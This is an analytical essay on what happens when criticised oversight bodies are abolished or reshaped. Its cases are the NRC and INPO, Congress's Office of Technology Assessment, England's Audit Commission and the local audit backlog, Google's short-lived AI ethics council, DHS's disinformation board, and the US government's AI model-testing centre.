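On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained away. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but misleading instrument readings made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they turned the flow down. About half the core melted. For years the AEC and its critics had argued mostly about large pipe breaks. The accident came from a small leak and poor training, which both sides had given far less attention. Critics can force a regulator to take one danger seriously without preparing it for others.

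President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. It concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety, and that its regulation still showed traces of the AEC's promotional outlook. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more authority. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, then imposed new requirements on operator training, control rooms and emergency planning. The NRC was only four years old when it received this severe criticism, and it emerged with more rules to enforce and a clearer chain of command. However, the accident had shown why it needed them, and most criticised institutions have no such event to point to.

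The utilities responded separately by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its inspectors visit each American plant, compare it with the best practice elsewhere and grade it. INPO sends the results to the company's chief executive, and executives learn how their plants compare with others when they meet. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that competitors agreed to this because, after Three Mile Island, every utility knew that another bad accident at any plant could end nuclear power for all of them.

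Chemical companies had a similar fear after Bhopal, but Responsible Care began without inspections. INPO had inspectors from the start, and the regulator behind it, the NRC, could close a plant. INPO needed the regulator at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, where it had criticised the management for years without much result. The NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then added a scathing assessment of its own, and the company's top executives left the following year.

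Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer across the industry during the 1980s and 1990s. INPO deserves some of the credit, but so do the NRC's new rules, and nobody has convincingly separated their effects. INPO had become a serious institution for industry self-inspection, but outsiders can't easily check its contribution because its plant reports are confidential. A campaign group sued to obtain copies that INPO had given the NRC, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

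### An office that had already answered its critics

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies for its committees. OTA had no regulatory role, so it depended on its reputation among legislators, which it nearly lost at the start. Republicans complained that Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chairman of its board, was running it for his own purposes.

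The law already required equal numbers from each party on the board. OTA then made its studies harder to accuse of bias, especially under John Gibbons, its director from 1979. Each study had an advisory panel that included opposing interests. Outside reviewers checked the drafts, and the finished report set out options for Congress without recommending one. The conservative Republicans Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley eventually sat on the board beside Kennedy. OTA's closing report, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, describes a "cordial spirit of bipartisanship" there. People tend to write kindly about their own closed office, but some Republican board members did fight to save it.

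These safeguards caused other problems. A study often took more than a year, which could be too long for a committee facing a vote, and a report without a recommendation gave no politician a victory to remember. OTA also worked mainly for committee chairs, so most ordinary members had little to do with it. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written in the months when OTA was under threat, argues that OTA's responses to its first critics limited how it could respond to the new ones. OTA had earned trust by refusing to take sides, so it was badly placed to campaign for itself.

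OTA came under threat in November 1994, when Republicans won both houses of Congress after promising to shrink the government. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself. The Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to eliminate it and argued that the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions, could probably take over many of its duties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the critics' central charge was that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. They named the research service itself, the General Accounting Office, the National Academies and universities as possible substitutes.

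OTA's defenders answered that the substitutes did different work. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy* distinguishes its long technical studies from the General Accounting Office's evaluations of existing programmes and the research service's rapid briefings. The argument made little difference. In March 1995 the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Amo Houghton, a Republican on OTA's board, had said Congress was in a "scorch and burn" mood. Robert Walker, chairman of the House Science Committee, thought OTA was in "real trouble" with the committees that controlled the money. The House voted narrowly that summer to keep a smaller OTA, but Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* reports that negotiators from the two chambers settled on closing it on 27 July. The office shut on 29 September.

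### Criticism or the budget?

The timing suggests that Congress abolished OTA more to cut the budget than because of criticism. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* finds that the complaints of 1995 closely resembled those from the late 1960s and early 1970s, before OTA existed. OTA had faced such complaints for more than two decades, but the majority in Congress changed in 1995. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet* similarly concludes that the new majority mainly wanted moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere, which it could claim by cutting Congress's own staff first. The same round of cuts removed thousands of jobs from the General Accounting Office and from congressional committees.

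The critics may have had some influence on why OTA lost everything when the other support agencies lost only part of their budgets. They had already provided a reason for choosing OTA, and some conservatives had disliked it since the 1980s, when its studies cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile defence. It was also small, so Congress could announce a complete abolition with little political risk. The election had made it likely that some office would be closed, and old criticism probably helped to decide which one.

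The proposed substitutes had no new duty to replace OTA, and one of them, the General Accounting Office, was losing staff at the time. That office carried out its first pilot technology assessment in 2002, seven years after OTA closed. By 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010), Congress was dividing questions about technology among the National Academies, the Congressional Research Service and the renamed Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2019 GAO created a dedicated science and technology team, which has since grown to more than a hundred people and publishes technology assessments, including several on AI. Congress has arguably rebuilt a good part of OTA's capacity, 24 years after the closure.

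GAO's team has also made a revival of OTA less likely. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* describes how supporters in the House tried to reopen OTA in 2019. A review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the research service instead, and the final budget included no money for OTA. Congress has never repealed the 1972 act, which sets out OTA's duties and board, so OTA could reopen as soon as Congress funded it.

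### The Audit Commission

The harm from abolishing England's Audit Commission can be measured each year as a percentage. Every English council has to publish accounts, and an independent auditor has to give an opinion on whether they present a true and fair view. From 1983 the Commission appointed these auditors, employed most of them itself, set their code of practice and published the results nationally. Later governments also asked it to inspect and rate council services.

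INLOGOV's *Do 'sticky' institutions always survive?*, from a local government institute at the University of Birmingham, says that councils grew more hostile to the Commission as it gained these additional powers, and that the Commission had lost much of its support by 2010. Many of these critics wanted fewer inspections, but in August 2010 the new Conservative-led government announced that it would abolish the whole body, which surprised almost everyone, including the Commission.

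The UK government's *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission in new era of town hall transparency* justified abolition on the grounds that local people would hold councils to account themselves and taxpayers would save £50 million a year. Ministers were also looking for savings everywhere after the financial crisis and had promised to cut the number of public bodies. As with OTA, the Commission already had critics, and the decision to abolish it followed an election. The critics probably made abolition easier, since the Commission had few defenders.

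The government began dismantling the Commission before Parliament passed a new law. Ministers quickly cut its budget and ended some of its functions, according to Tonkiss's *Abolishing the Audit Commission* (2015). Private firms took over the audits that its own staff had carried out. Parliament passed the Local Audit and Accountability Act in January 2014, and the Commission closed on 31 March 2015. In the UK government's *Audit Commission abolition on course to save taxpayers over £1 billion* (2014), ministers claimed a far larger saving than they had first announced.

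Unlike OTA, the Commission had successors, and the UK government's *Audit Commission* page lists four. Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company created by the councils' association, managed the audit contracts. The National Audit Office, which audits central government, took over the code of practice. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates company audits, began inspecting the quality of the larger council audits, and the Cabinet Office received the Commission's work on detecting fraud. No one was responsible for the system as a whole. According to LocalGov, the Commission's controller of audit, Marcine Waterman, warned before the closure that the act did not provide for anyone to collect and report audit results nationally. Nobody took over the inspection of council performance either.

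### From 97% on time to 1%

Late audits had been rare. For 2012/13, 99% of councils had an audit opinion by the deadline, up from just over 90% a year earlier (Johnstone, *Audit Commission hails improvement in local financial reporting*, 2013). The following year, 352 of 356 councils did (Public Finance, *Audit Commission raises transparency concerns in final audit oversight report*, 2014). The figures below cover a slightly wider group that includes police and fire bodies. Most come from the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) and *Progress update* (2023). The 1% for 2022/23 is from the UK government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*.

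| Accounts for | Deadline for audited accounts | Months between draft and audited accounts | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 30 September 2015 | 3 | 97% |
| 2015/16 | 30 September 2016 | 3 | 97% |
| 2016/17 | 30 September 2017 | 3 | 95% |
| 2017/18 | 31 July 2018 | 2 | 87% |
| 2018/19 | 31 July 2019 | 2 | 57% |
| 2019/20 | 30 November 2020 | 3 | 45% |
| 2020/21 | 30 September 2021 | 2 | 9% |
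| 2021/22 | 30 November 2022 | 4 | 12% |
| 2022/23 | 30 September 2023 | 4 | 1% |

In the first three years after the closure, auditors met the deadline almost as often as before. They were still working under contracts that the Commission had signed and PSAA had inherited. Anyone judging the abolition in 2017 would have found a saving and no visible harm. New contracts began with the 2018/19 accounts, and the share of audits finished on time fell that year from 87% to 57%.

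PSAA had given price half the marks when it chose firms for the new contracts. Fees fell, and firms found the work less attractive. PSAA also believed it had no legal power to write a delivery date into a contract, so a firm that missed the deadline faced few consequences. In 2018 Sir John Kingman, who was reviewing the Financial Reporting Council for the government, called the arrangements for local audit "fragmented and piecemeal" and found that no single body was looking for problems across the system.

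### What else made audits late

The Commission's absence explains only part of the collapse. Starting with the 2017/18 accounts, the government made the deadline two months earlier, hoping that the public would take more interest in accounts published sooner. This helps to explain the first drop but can't explain the later ones, because auditors had three months for the 2019/20 accounts and still completed fewer than half on time.

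Auditors also had more to do. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the Financial Reporting Council demanded more thorough checks from audit firms, including on the value of council buildings and pension funds. Many council finance officers thought these checks were a poor use of time. Some councils had borrowed to invest in commercial property, which made their accounts harder to audit. Councils and audit firms were both short of experienced accountants. Then, partway through the 2019/20 audits, staff had to work from home because of the pandemic.

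In 2019/20 the five main audit firms each completed only 37% to 54% of their audits on time, so the delays were not the fault of a single firm. The National Audit Office found that between 2018/19 and 2019/20 timeliness worsened at every type of council but hardly changed at police and fire bodies, which belonged to the same audit system. That suggests that trouble within councils contributed to the decline, or at least that their accounts were harder to audit. The LGA, which represents councils, also calls the causes complex.

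A national commission could have seen the delays spreading, raised fees and moved staff to the worst cases, as the old one had the power to do, though it could not have prevented the pandemic or the shortage of accountants. A fair reading is that several shocks arrived together and the 2014 act had left nobody able to respond. These figures cannot show how much each contributed.

### Six years from diagnosis to repair

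In 2019 the government asked Sir Tony Redmond, a former local government ombudsman, to review local audit. His September 2020 report recommended a new regulator to procure audits, manage the contracts, set the code and monitor performance. This would have reunited many of the functions that the 2014 act had divided. Civil Service World's *MHCLG 'needs new regulator' to oversee council audit work* noted that the proposal came ten years after ministers announced the Commission's abolition.

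Ministers gave councils some money for higher fees but rejected the single regulator in 2021. They preferred to give the leading role to a new body that would replace the Financial Reporting Council, but Parliament had yet to create it. Its expected start slipped from 2023 to 2024 at the earliest. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts had warned that the problems couldn't wait that long, and it later called the audit delays "shocking". By November 2022 auditors had 632 opinions outstanding.

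The backlog eventually reached almost 1,000 audits, according to *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026), from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute. In 2024 a new government set final dates by which councils had to publish their accounts, whether or not the auditor had finished. An auditor who ran out of time issued a disclaimer, a statement that the auditor can't give an opinion. This cleared most of the backlog without supplying the missing assurance. For the 2024/25 accounts of 457 bodies, PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) records 183 clean opinions at the February 2026 deadline and 188 disclaimers caused by it.

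The damage spread to the national accounts. In June 2026 the head of the National Audit Office declined for the third year running to give an opinion on the accounts of the whole British public sector, because he lacked assurance about English councils. Dunton (2026) reported in *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year running* that only 5% of these councils had submitted audited figures on time. PSAA had also told councils to expect audit fees to rise by about 150% under the contracts that began in 2023. Some of the saving from abolition had come from fees too low to keep enough auditors in the work, and councils are now losing that saving to higher fees.

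Parliament legislated for a new body, the Local Audit Office, in the English Devolution and Community Empowerment Act 2026. The office opened on 1 December 2026, more than eleven years after the Commission closed, and will take on its duties in stages until April 2027. According to *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026), it will appoint and oversee auditors, set standards and try to spot problems early. Ministers can also ask it to examine councils whose accounts are persistently late or inadequate. According to the UK government's *Local audit reform*, the reforms will also allow public bodies to carry out audits again.

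This resembles Redmond's proposal closely enough to credit his review with much of the design, but it took the near-total failure of the old arrangement and a change of government to get it adopted. The new office will need time to find experienced auditors. In October 2026, Lepper (2026) reported in *Survey reveals audit still struggling* that the office's chairman, Bill Butler, had given MPs a stark warning about local audit that summer. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils, proposes in *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026) to abolish the 2015 code that told councils which data to publish. The code dates from a time when the promise was that local people would keep watch over spending themselves.

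### Whether the successor came first

Congress abolished the AEC and named the new nuclear regulator in the same act, and the handover took a hundred days. It closed OTA without assigning its duties to anyone, and the first partial substitute appeared seven years later. Parliament assigned the Audit Commission's main functions fourteen months before the closure, but it divided them among several bodies and made no one answerable for the overall result. By the time the old contracts expired, there was nobody to notice or act on the first signs of failure. Naming a successor in law before the old body closes seems necessary for a smooth replacement, but it is clearly not sufficient.

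The order of events depended on legal requirements as well as good planning. Utilities could not run a reactor without a federal licence, so ending the AEC's regulatory work without a successor would have stopped the industry, and the industry itself needed one. Councils were legally required to have their accounts audited, so somebody had to take over the contracts. No law required anyone to read an OTA report before acting, and OTA's work could stop without interrupting anyone else's. A government institute that tests AI models by voluntary agreement is closer to OTA, because companies can release a model without its approval, so its supporters can't count on the industry to demand a replacement if it is abolished.

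What the critics asked for also mattered. Opponents of the AEC had asked for a separate regulator for years, so Congress had a design to adopt when the energy crisis gave it the chance. OTA's critics only gave assurances that other agencies could do its work, and nobody made those agencies responsible for it. In England, the design for a replacement was missing until Redmond wrote one five years after the Commission closed. By then, the audits he wanted to fix were already late.

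## Google's AI ethics council and the US disinformation board

England's Audit Commission had operated for 32 years when it closed, so anyone could compare audits of local councils before and after. Two more recent bodies closed before they had produced anything to compare. Google ended its outside council on AI in 2019, nine days after announcing it. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paused its disinformation board in 2022 after about three weeks and abolished it that August. Whether anything was lost when these bodies closed depends on what Google and DHS did next.

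### Nine days at Google

In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a charter for the kinds of AI it would and would not build. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, who ran Google's global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Its eight members, all from outside Google, would discuss the hardest questions the charter raised, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would meet four times that year and had no power to stop a product. Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

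The members of Google's council included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Many Google employees objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also revived an old quarrel among employees, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

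Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council on 30 March. In a statement quoted by Business Insider, he said it was not "the right forum" for him to do this work. Google staff started a petition the next day, according to the timeline in The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019).

The petition called for James's removal. Its organisers argued that AI tends to harm people who already face discrimination, and that Google had given a seat to someone hostile to them. Google defended the choice by saying that James brought "diversity of thought". In the letter, quoted by Boing Boing (2019), the employees called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity". An extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* shows that they wanted representatives of vulnerable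 communities at the centre of such decisions. Their request for different members assumed that some such body should exist.

On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. By then more than 2,300 employees and 300 outside supporters had signed the organisers' petition. The organisers celebrated the closure in a post reproduced by Common Dreams (2019), writing, "ATEAC is over, and we did this together," using the council's initials.

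Google never explained in detail why it closed the council instead of replacing one member. It probably did so because every other choice was worse for the company. Republicans were already accusing Google of political bias, and dismissing James would have given them an example. Keeping her would have prolonged the revolt and perhaps led more members to leave. The council had no staff, legal duties or unfinished work, so Google lost little by closing it. Critics who want to fix such a council can't assume that its owner will fix it rather than close it.

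### What Google used instead

Google already had an internal review process when it announced the council. VentureBeat reported that six months after publishing its AI principles, Google had completed more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. The internal reviewers therefore did not replace the council, and would probably have worked in much the same way if the council had survived.

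They also had more power than the council would have had. Reuters (2021) described a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers in Google's cloud business that considered a financial firm's request for help deciding whom to lend to. In October 2020 it voted unanimously against the project, because a system trained on past lending might repeat past discrimination. It then ruled out all such deals until researchers could address the problem, although Google thought the market might be worth billions of dollars a year. Another committee blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that the company had planned to add to a tool for classifying faces. Most of this account comes from the executives who ran the process, so it probably presents the committees favorably.

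Google still sought outside advice, but mostly in less public ways. Its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reports more than 100 workshops, panels, "closed-door dialogues" and other events over the year. The best-documented case concerns a product that recognises celebrities in film and television archives. Google hired BSR, a nonprofit consultancy on business and human rights, to assess the product, and BSR warned that customers might use it for surveillance. According to the *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), the product team adopted BSR's recommendations, selling the tool only to vetted customers, defining "celebrity" narrowly and letting celebrities opt out. BSR later helped Google study international norms on surveillance, according to the *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

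That is more practical influence than a council meeting once a quarter could have expected. But Google chose BSR, set its question and paid for its work. *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page summary by Google, says that reviewers consult "trusted external advisors" only "if necessary" and that senior executives decide cases that affect several products. The council's members, by contrast, would have been known by name and free to complain publicly if Google ignored them.

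Internal review can also serve the company's reputation. Dave and Dastin reported that Google had begun requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying sensitive topics such as categorising people by race or political affiliation. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research on AI ethics, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* reported that the company had made its research review more consistent and transparent after a "prominent researcher" left. So criticism changed an internal procedure, but only after Google had lost one of its best-known internal critics.

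Google's reviewers had more power than the council but less independence, and outsiders could see much less of their work. They also had to apply whatever principles the company's leaders chose. Google had no outside council to object when it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025.

### The disinformation board's unclear mandate

Several agencies within DHS were already countering false information by 2021, but no common rules governed their work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect elections, had run a website correcting rumours about the 2020 vote and passed reports from election officials to social media companies. The border agency tried to counter false claims that smugglers made to migrants.

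A September 2021 memo gave the Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, three options: leave everything to the agencies, create a board to set minimum safeguards, or appoint a powerful coordinator. The memo recommended the board, which would protect privacy and free speech and "would not play a role in coordinating or overseeing operations". Mayorkas agreed to a board, but the charter that officials completed in early 2022 expanded its role. The board would now coordinate the agencies' efforts, review their funding proposals and act as the department's point of contact with companies and state governments. The agencies would still carry out the operations.

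Grassley and Hawley (2022), two Republican senators, made these documents public in June 2022 with a letter to Mayorkas. Mayorkas had mentioned the board to Congress in late April, so during the weeks that mattered most, the public knew its alarming name, the Disinformation Governance Board, but very little about its powers.

Republicans called the board a censorship office. They also attacked its director, the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz, for old social media posts, including some from 2016 that spread a since-discredited story about a secret server linking Donald Trump to a Russian bank. Grassley and Hawley asked how a board under her leadership could recognise disinformation if she could not.

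Opposition was not limited to one party. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Knight First Amendment Institute and Protect Democracy, three groups that defend civil liberties or democratic institutions, wrote to Mayorkas on 3 May. According to Protect Democracy (2022), the groups later welcomed an advisory panel's recommendation to drop the board, for the reasons given in their letter. Some current and former officials also had doubts, according to Crime and Justice News' *Homeland Security Agency Cancels Disinformation Board*.

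Mayorkas told senators on 4 May that the board was a working group that would develop guidelines and guardrails. The charter partly supports him, but Grassley and Hawley had a point when they said the board's role went further. The board's remit included "malinformation", which CISA defined as information based on fact but used out of context to mislead. Civil libertarians have good reason to worry about a government board concerned with true statements. But the charter gave the board no power to order a company to remove a post, and the September memo warned that DHS should not become an "all-purpose arbiter of truth".

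DHS paused the board on 18 May and Jankowicz resigned. According to the Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*, Mayorkas then asked Michael Chertoff, who led the department under President George W. Bush, and Jamie Gorelick, a deputy attorney general under President Clinton, to report within 75 days. Their panel concluded in July that no board was needed. On 24 August the department's advisory council agreed unanimously, and Mayorkas shut down the board the same day.

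There is unusually good evidence that criticism closed the disinformation board. Newly elected majorities looking for cuts closed the Office of Technology Assessment and the Audit Commission, but the secretary who created the disinformation board abolished it within four months, with no change of government and no budget crisis. Congressional elections were due in November, though, which probably made the administration less willing to defend an unpopular project.

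### What happened to the work on disinformation

The agencies continued their work on false information. Chertoff and Gorelick wanted them to, as long as they addressed only false information that interfered with the department's own duties. According to The Washington Times (2022), Chertoff said that officials had no "red pencil" for correcting every falsehood in the world. About 15 people at CISA worked on false information, and another 15 analysed it in the department's intelligence office.

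The coordination problem also remained. Two weeks before DHS abolished the board, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Needs a Unified Strategy to Counter Disinformation Campaigns* (2022) found that the department had no overall strategy for countering disinformation on social media. It also reported that officials elsewhere in the intelligence community were unsure whether CISA or the department's intelligence office was in charge. The auditors had finished their fieldwork before the board began, so they were not judging it, but they described much the same gap it was meant to fill. They partly blamed leadership turnover, with four acting secretaries in less than two years. DHS promised a strategy by the end of August 2023.

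The board was also meant to give the agencies common safeguards for privacy and free speech. Bloomberg Government's *Council Urges Mayorkas to End Embattled Disinformation Board* (2022) described it as guardrails for work that DHS had been doing for years. Critics who feared government pressure on speech had closed the board that was supposed to write the rules, but the operations they feared continued, still reviewed by the department's lawyers and its privacy and civil liberties offices.

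Those operations lasted until the next change of government. The Biden administration often warned the public about foreign influence campaigns during the 2024 election, according to *Dismantling of federal efforts to monitor election interference*, an Associated Press report on iNFOnews.ca. In early 2025 the Trump administration began removing the people who did this work. CISA put members of its disinformation team on leave, along with two people who had already moved to other jobs in the department, CyberScoop reported. On 5 February the new attorney general disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, according to CBS News. The State Department closed its centre for countering foreign propaganda.

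By that November, California's election office was complaining that CISA had eliminated the staff dedicated to election security and foreign influence and withdrawn from a task force that supported county election offices. The office told the Associated Press that state officials nationwide had lost a "critical federal partnership" (*Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*, 2025).

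This was the real gap, and it opened two and a half years after the board closed. The 2024 election explains it far better than the 2022 campaign against the board does, although Trump made a similar argument about censorship. Had the board survived, it would almost certainly not have protected the agencies' teams, because it had no basis in statute and a new secretary could have quickly revoked its charter.

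### Whether the closures cost much

The argument that Google lost little by closing the council is mainly that it was poorly designed. Soon after it closed, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* collected the views of more than a dozen specialists. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme, doubted that four meetings a year could redirect research or products. Several others wanted a board with the authority to reject projects. The writer Adam Greenfield thought it might be for the best that the "fig leaf" had gone. Most wanted Google to try again with something better, a very different aim from that of the disinformation board's opponents.

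Bryson, one of the council's eight members, thought its closure was a loss. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019), she wrote that the council was going to spend a whole day of its first meeting testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. She wrote that it was never supposed to control the company, and that its members were outspoken people whom Google would not have hired. She believed everyone would be less safe without it, including the people on whose behalf critics had attacked it.

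Bryson's argument is strongest on face recognition, where the council left a specific piece of work undone. BSR's assessment filled part of the gap, but it covered only one product, not the wider policy. Nobody can know whether the council would have improved that policy. The loss was probably small, because Google could have ignored the council's advice, but Bryson is right that critics of the membership had little reason to want the meeting cancelled.

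The inspector general's findings show that the disinformation board was responding to a real need, but not that it would have met that need. A body that half of Congress regards as a censor will struggle to reassure anyone about free speech, however careful its rules are.

The more serious worry is that closures like these discourage other organisations from creating similar boards. This is hard to test, because companies and ministers rarely announce the boards they decided not to create. The available examples mostly count against a general effect. Facebook, which had been planning its Oversight Board since 2018, named the first members in May 2020 and let them overrule the company on individual posts. But it had committed to the board before Google's council ran into trouble, so its example may not tell us much about a company starting afresh. In April 2024 Mayorkas himself convened an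 AI Safety and Security Board that included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so he had evidently not given up on boards, though he had chosen a less contentious subject.

Public criticism seems likely to have deterred some later work on disinformation. DHS did not revive its board under Mayorkas, but his own reviewers had told him it was unnecessary, and a lawsuit by Missouri and Louisiana made officials wary of contact with social media companies until the Supreme Court rejected it in June 2024. Fear of another campaign may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from those of the review and the lawsuit.

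Google's later conduct suggests that public criticism can also push outside advice into private. Google kept asking outsiders for advice, as Bryson had predicted, but relied on consultants and private discussions that gave critics much less to attack. Some of the trouble in 2019 came from a poor launch, which would have been easy to fix. Google had not explained how it chose the members, and Raicu thought an explanation might have changed the argument that followed. DHS made a similar mistake when it announced a board without releasing its charter. An organisation could learn from either case to publish more before it starts, but keeping its next advisers out of public view is easier.

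## The US government's AI testing centre

The US government's AI testing centre, like the disinformation board, began without a statute to protect it. It grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The centre stayed open and now has its third name, and a House committee has voted unanimously to write it into law. But it has lost much of its independence, and the White House has restricted what it can publish.

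### Three names in three years

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London in November 2023, during the week of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department wanted it to write guidance for developers, help set standards and test advanced models. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had published the results of joint tests of one model from each company.

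In June 2025 Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name and made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported, although many people had expected it to give up safety work and help the industry move faster. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and another in May 2026.

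The same month, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the new terms allowed tests in classified environments, which is useful when testing a model's knowledge of weapons draws on government secrets. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the testers come from several agencies and form a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which the centre oversees. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to the Miami Herald, but it had published only a handful.

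The centre took its present name, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026, and the work stayed much the same.

The centre has had little money under all three of its names. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives its 2026 appropriation as up to $10 million, the same ceiling as in 2024. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funds at about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The British institute has more than three times as many staff. Even so, Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend.

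### Critics who wanted opposite things

Republicans attacked the institute mainly as part of Biden's AI policy. In their 2024 platform, they promised to repeal his executive order on AI, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. When Lutnick renamed the institute, he said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, but the worry about regulation had some basis. Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, and a government that knows how to test models is better placed to make testing compulsory. Some of the institute's supporters hoped it would. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, welcomed the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic partly because they might lead to binding rules.

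Haven complained that the institute was too weak. The full agreements were secret, and the announcement named no consequence for a company that ignored a bad result. The institute also had to recruit people whom private companies might pay nearly $1 million a year. Two years later, Transformer made much the same complaint. Nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, so its expertise has little effect on what happens to a model.

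Other critics thought the institute was too interested in speculative dangers. In December 2023 Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They warned that work on AI safety was often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from other experts. They wanted NIST to choose projects openly and on scientific merit. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff objected to Christiano's expected appointment because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously.

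The renamed centre answered this complaint in almost the same words by promising to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks. But the institute's joint tests with Britain in 2024 had already covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the centre's current subjects, so the official description probably changed more than the testing did. The institute's interest in fairness was a clearer loss. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the institute's outside research partners.

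### Why companies defended their tester

In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the institute permanent in law. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported a similar bill in 2026 and said that NIST lacked resources (Office of Senator Young, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026). OpenAI called for a stronger centre in June 2026.

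These companies may sincerely want better tests. The centre can also give them access to classified knowledge and warn them privately about a flaw, and it can't block a release. Some of its defenders may hope that a federal centre will spare them from differing state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft would formally establish the centre with $100 million and block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. That block could be worth far more than $100 million to a company that dislikes state regulation.

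That combination also reduced support for the centre. Transformer reported that most Democrats found the restriction on state laws too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

### A director removed within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. A department official told the conservative news site The Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being processed as a new employee (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, an account that MeriTalk's *CAISI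 Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats.

The Post's account fits the circumstances better. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. This had little to do with the centre's own record.

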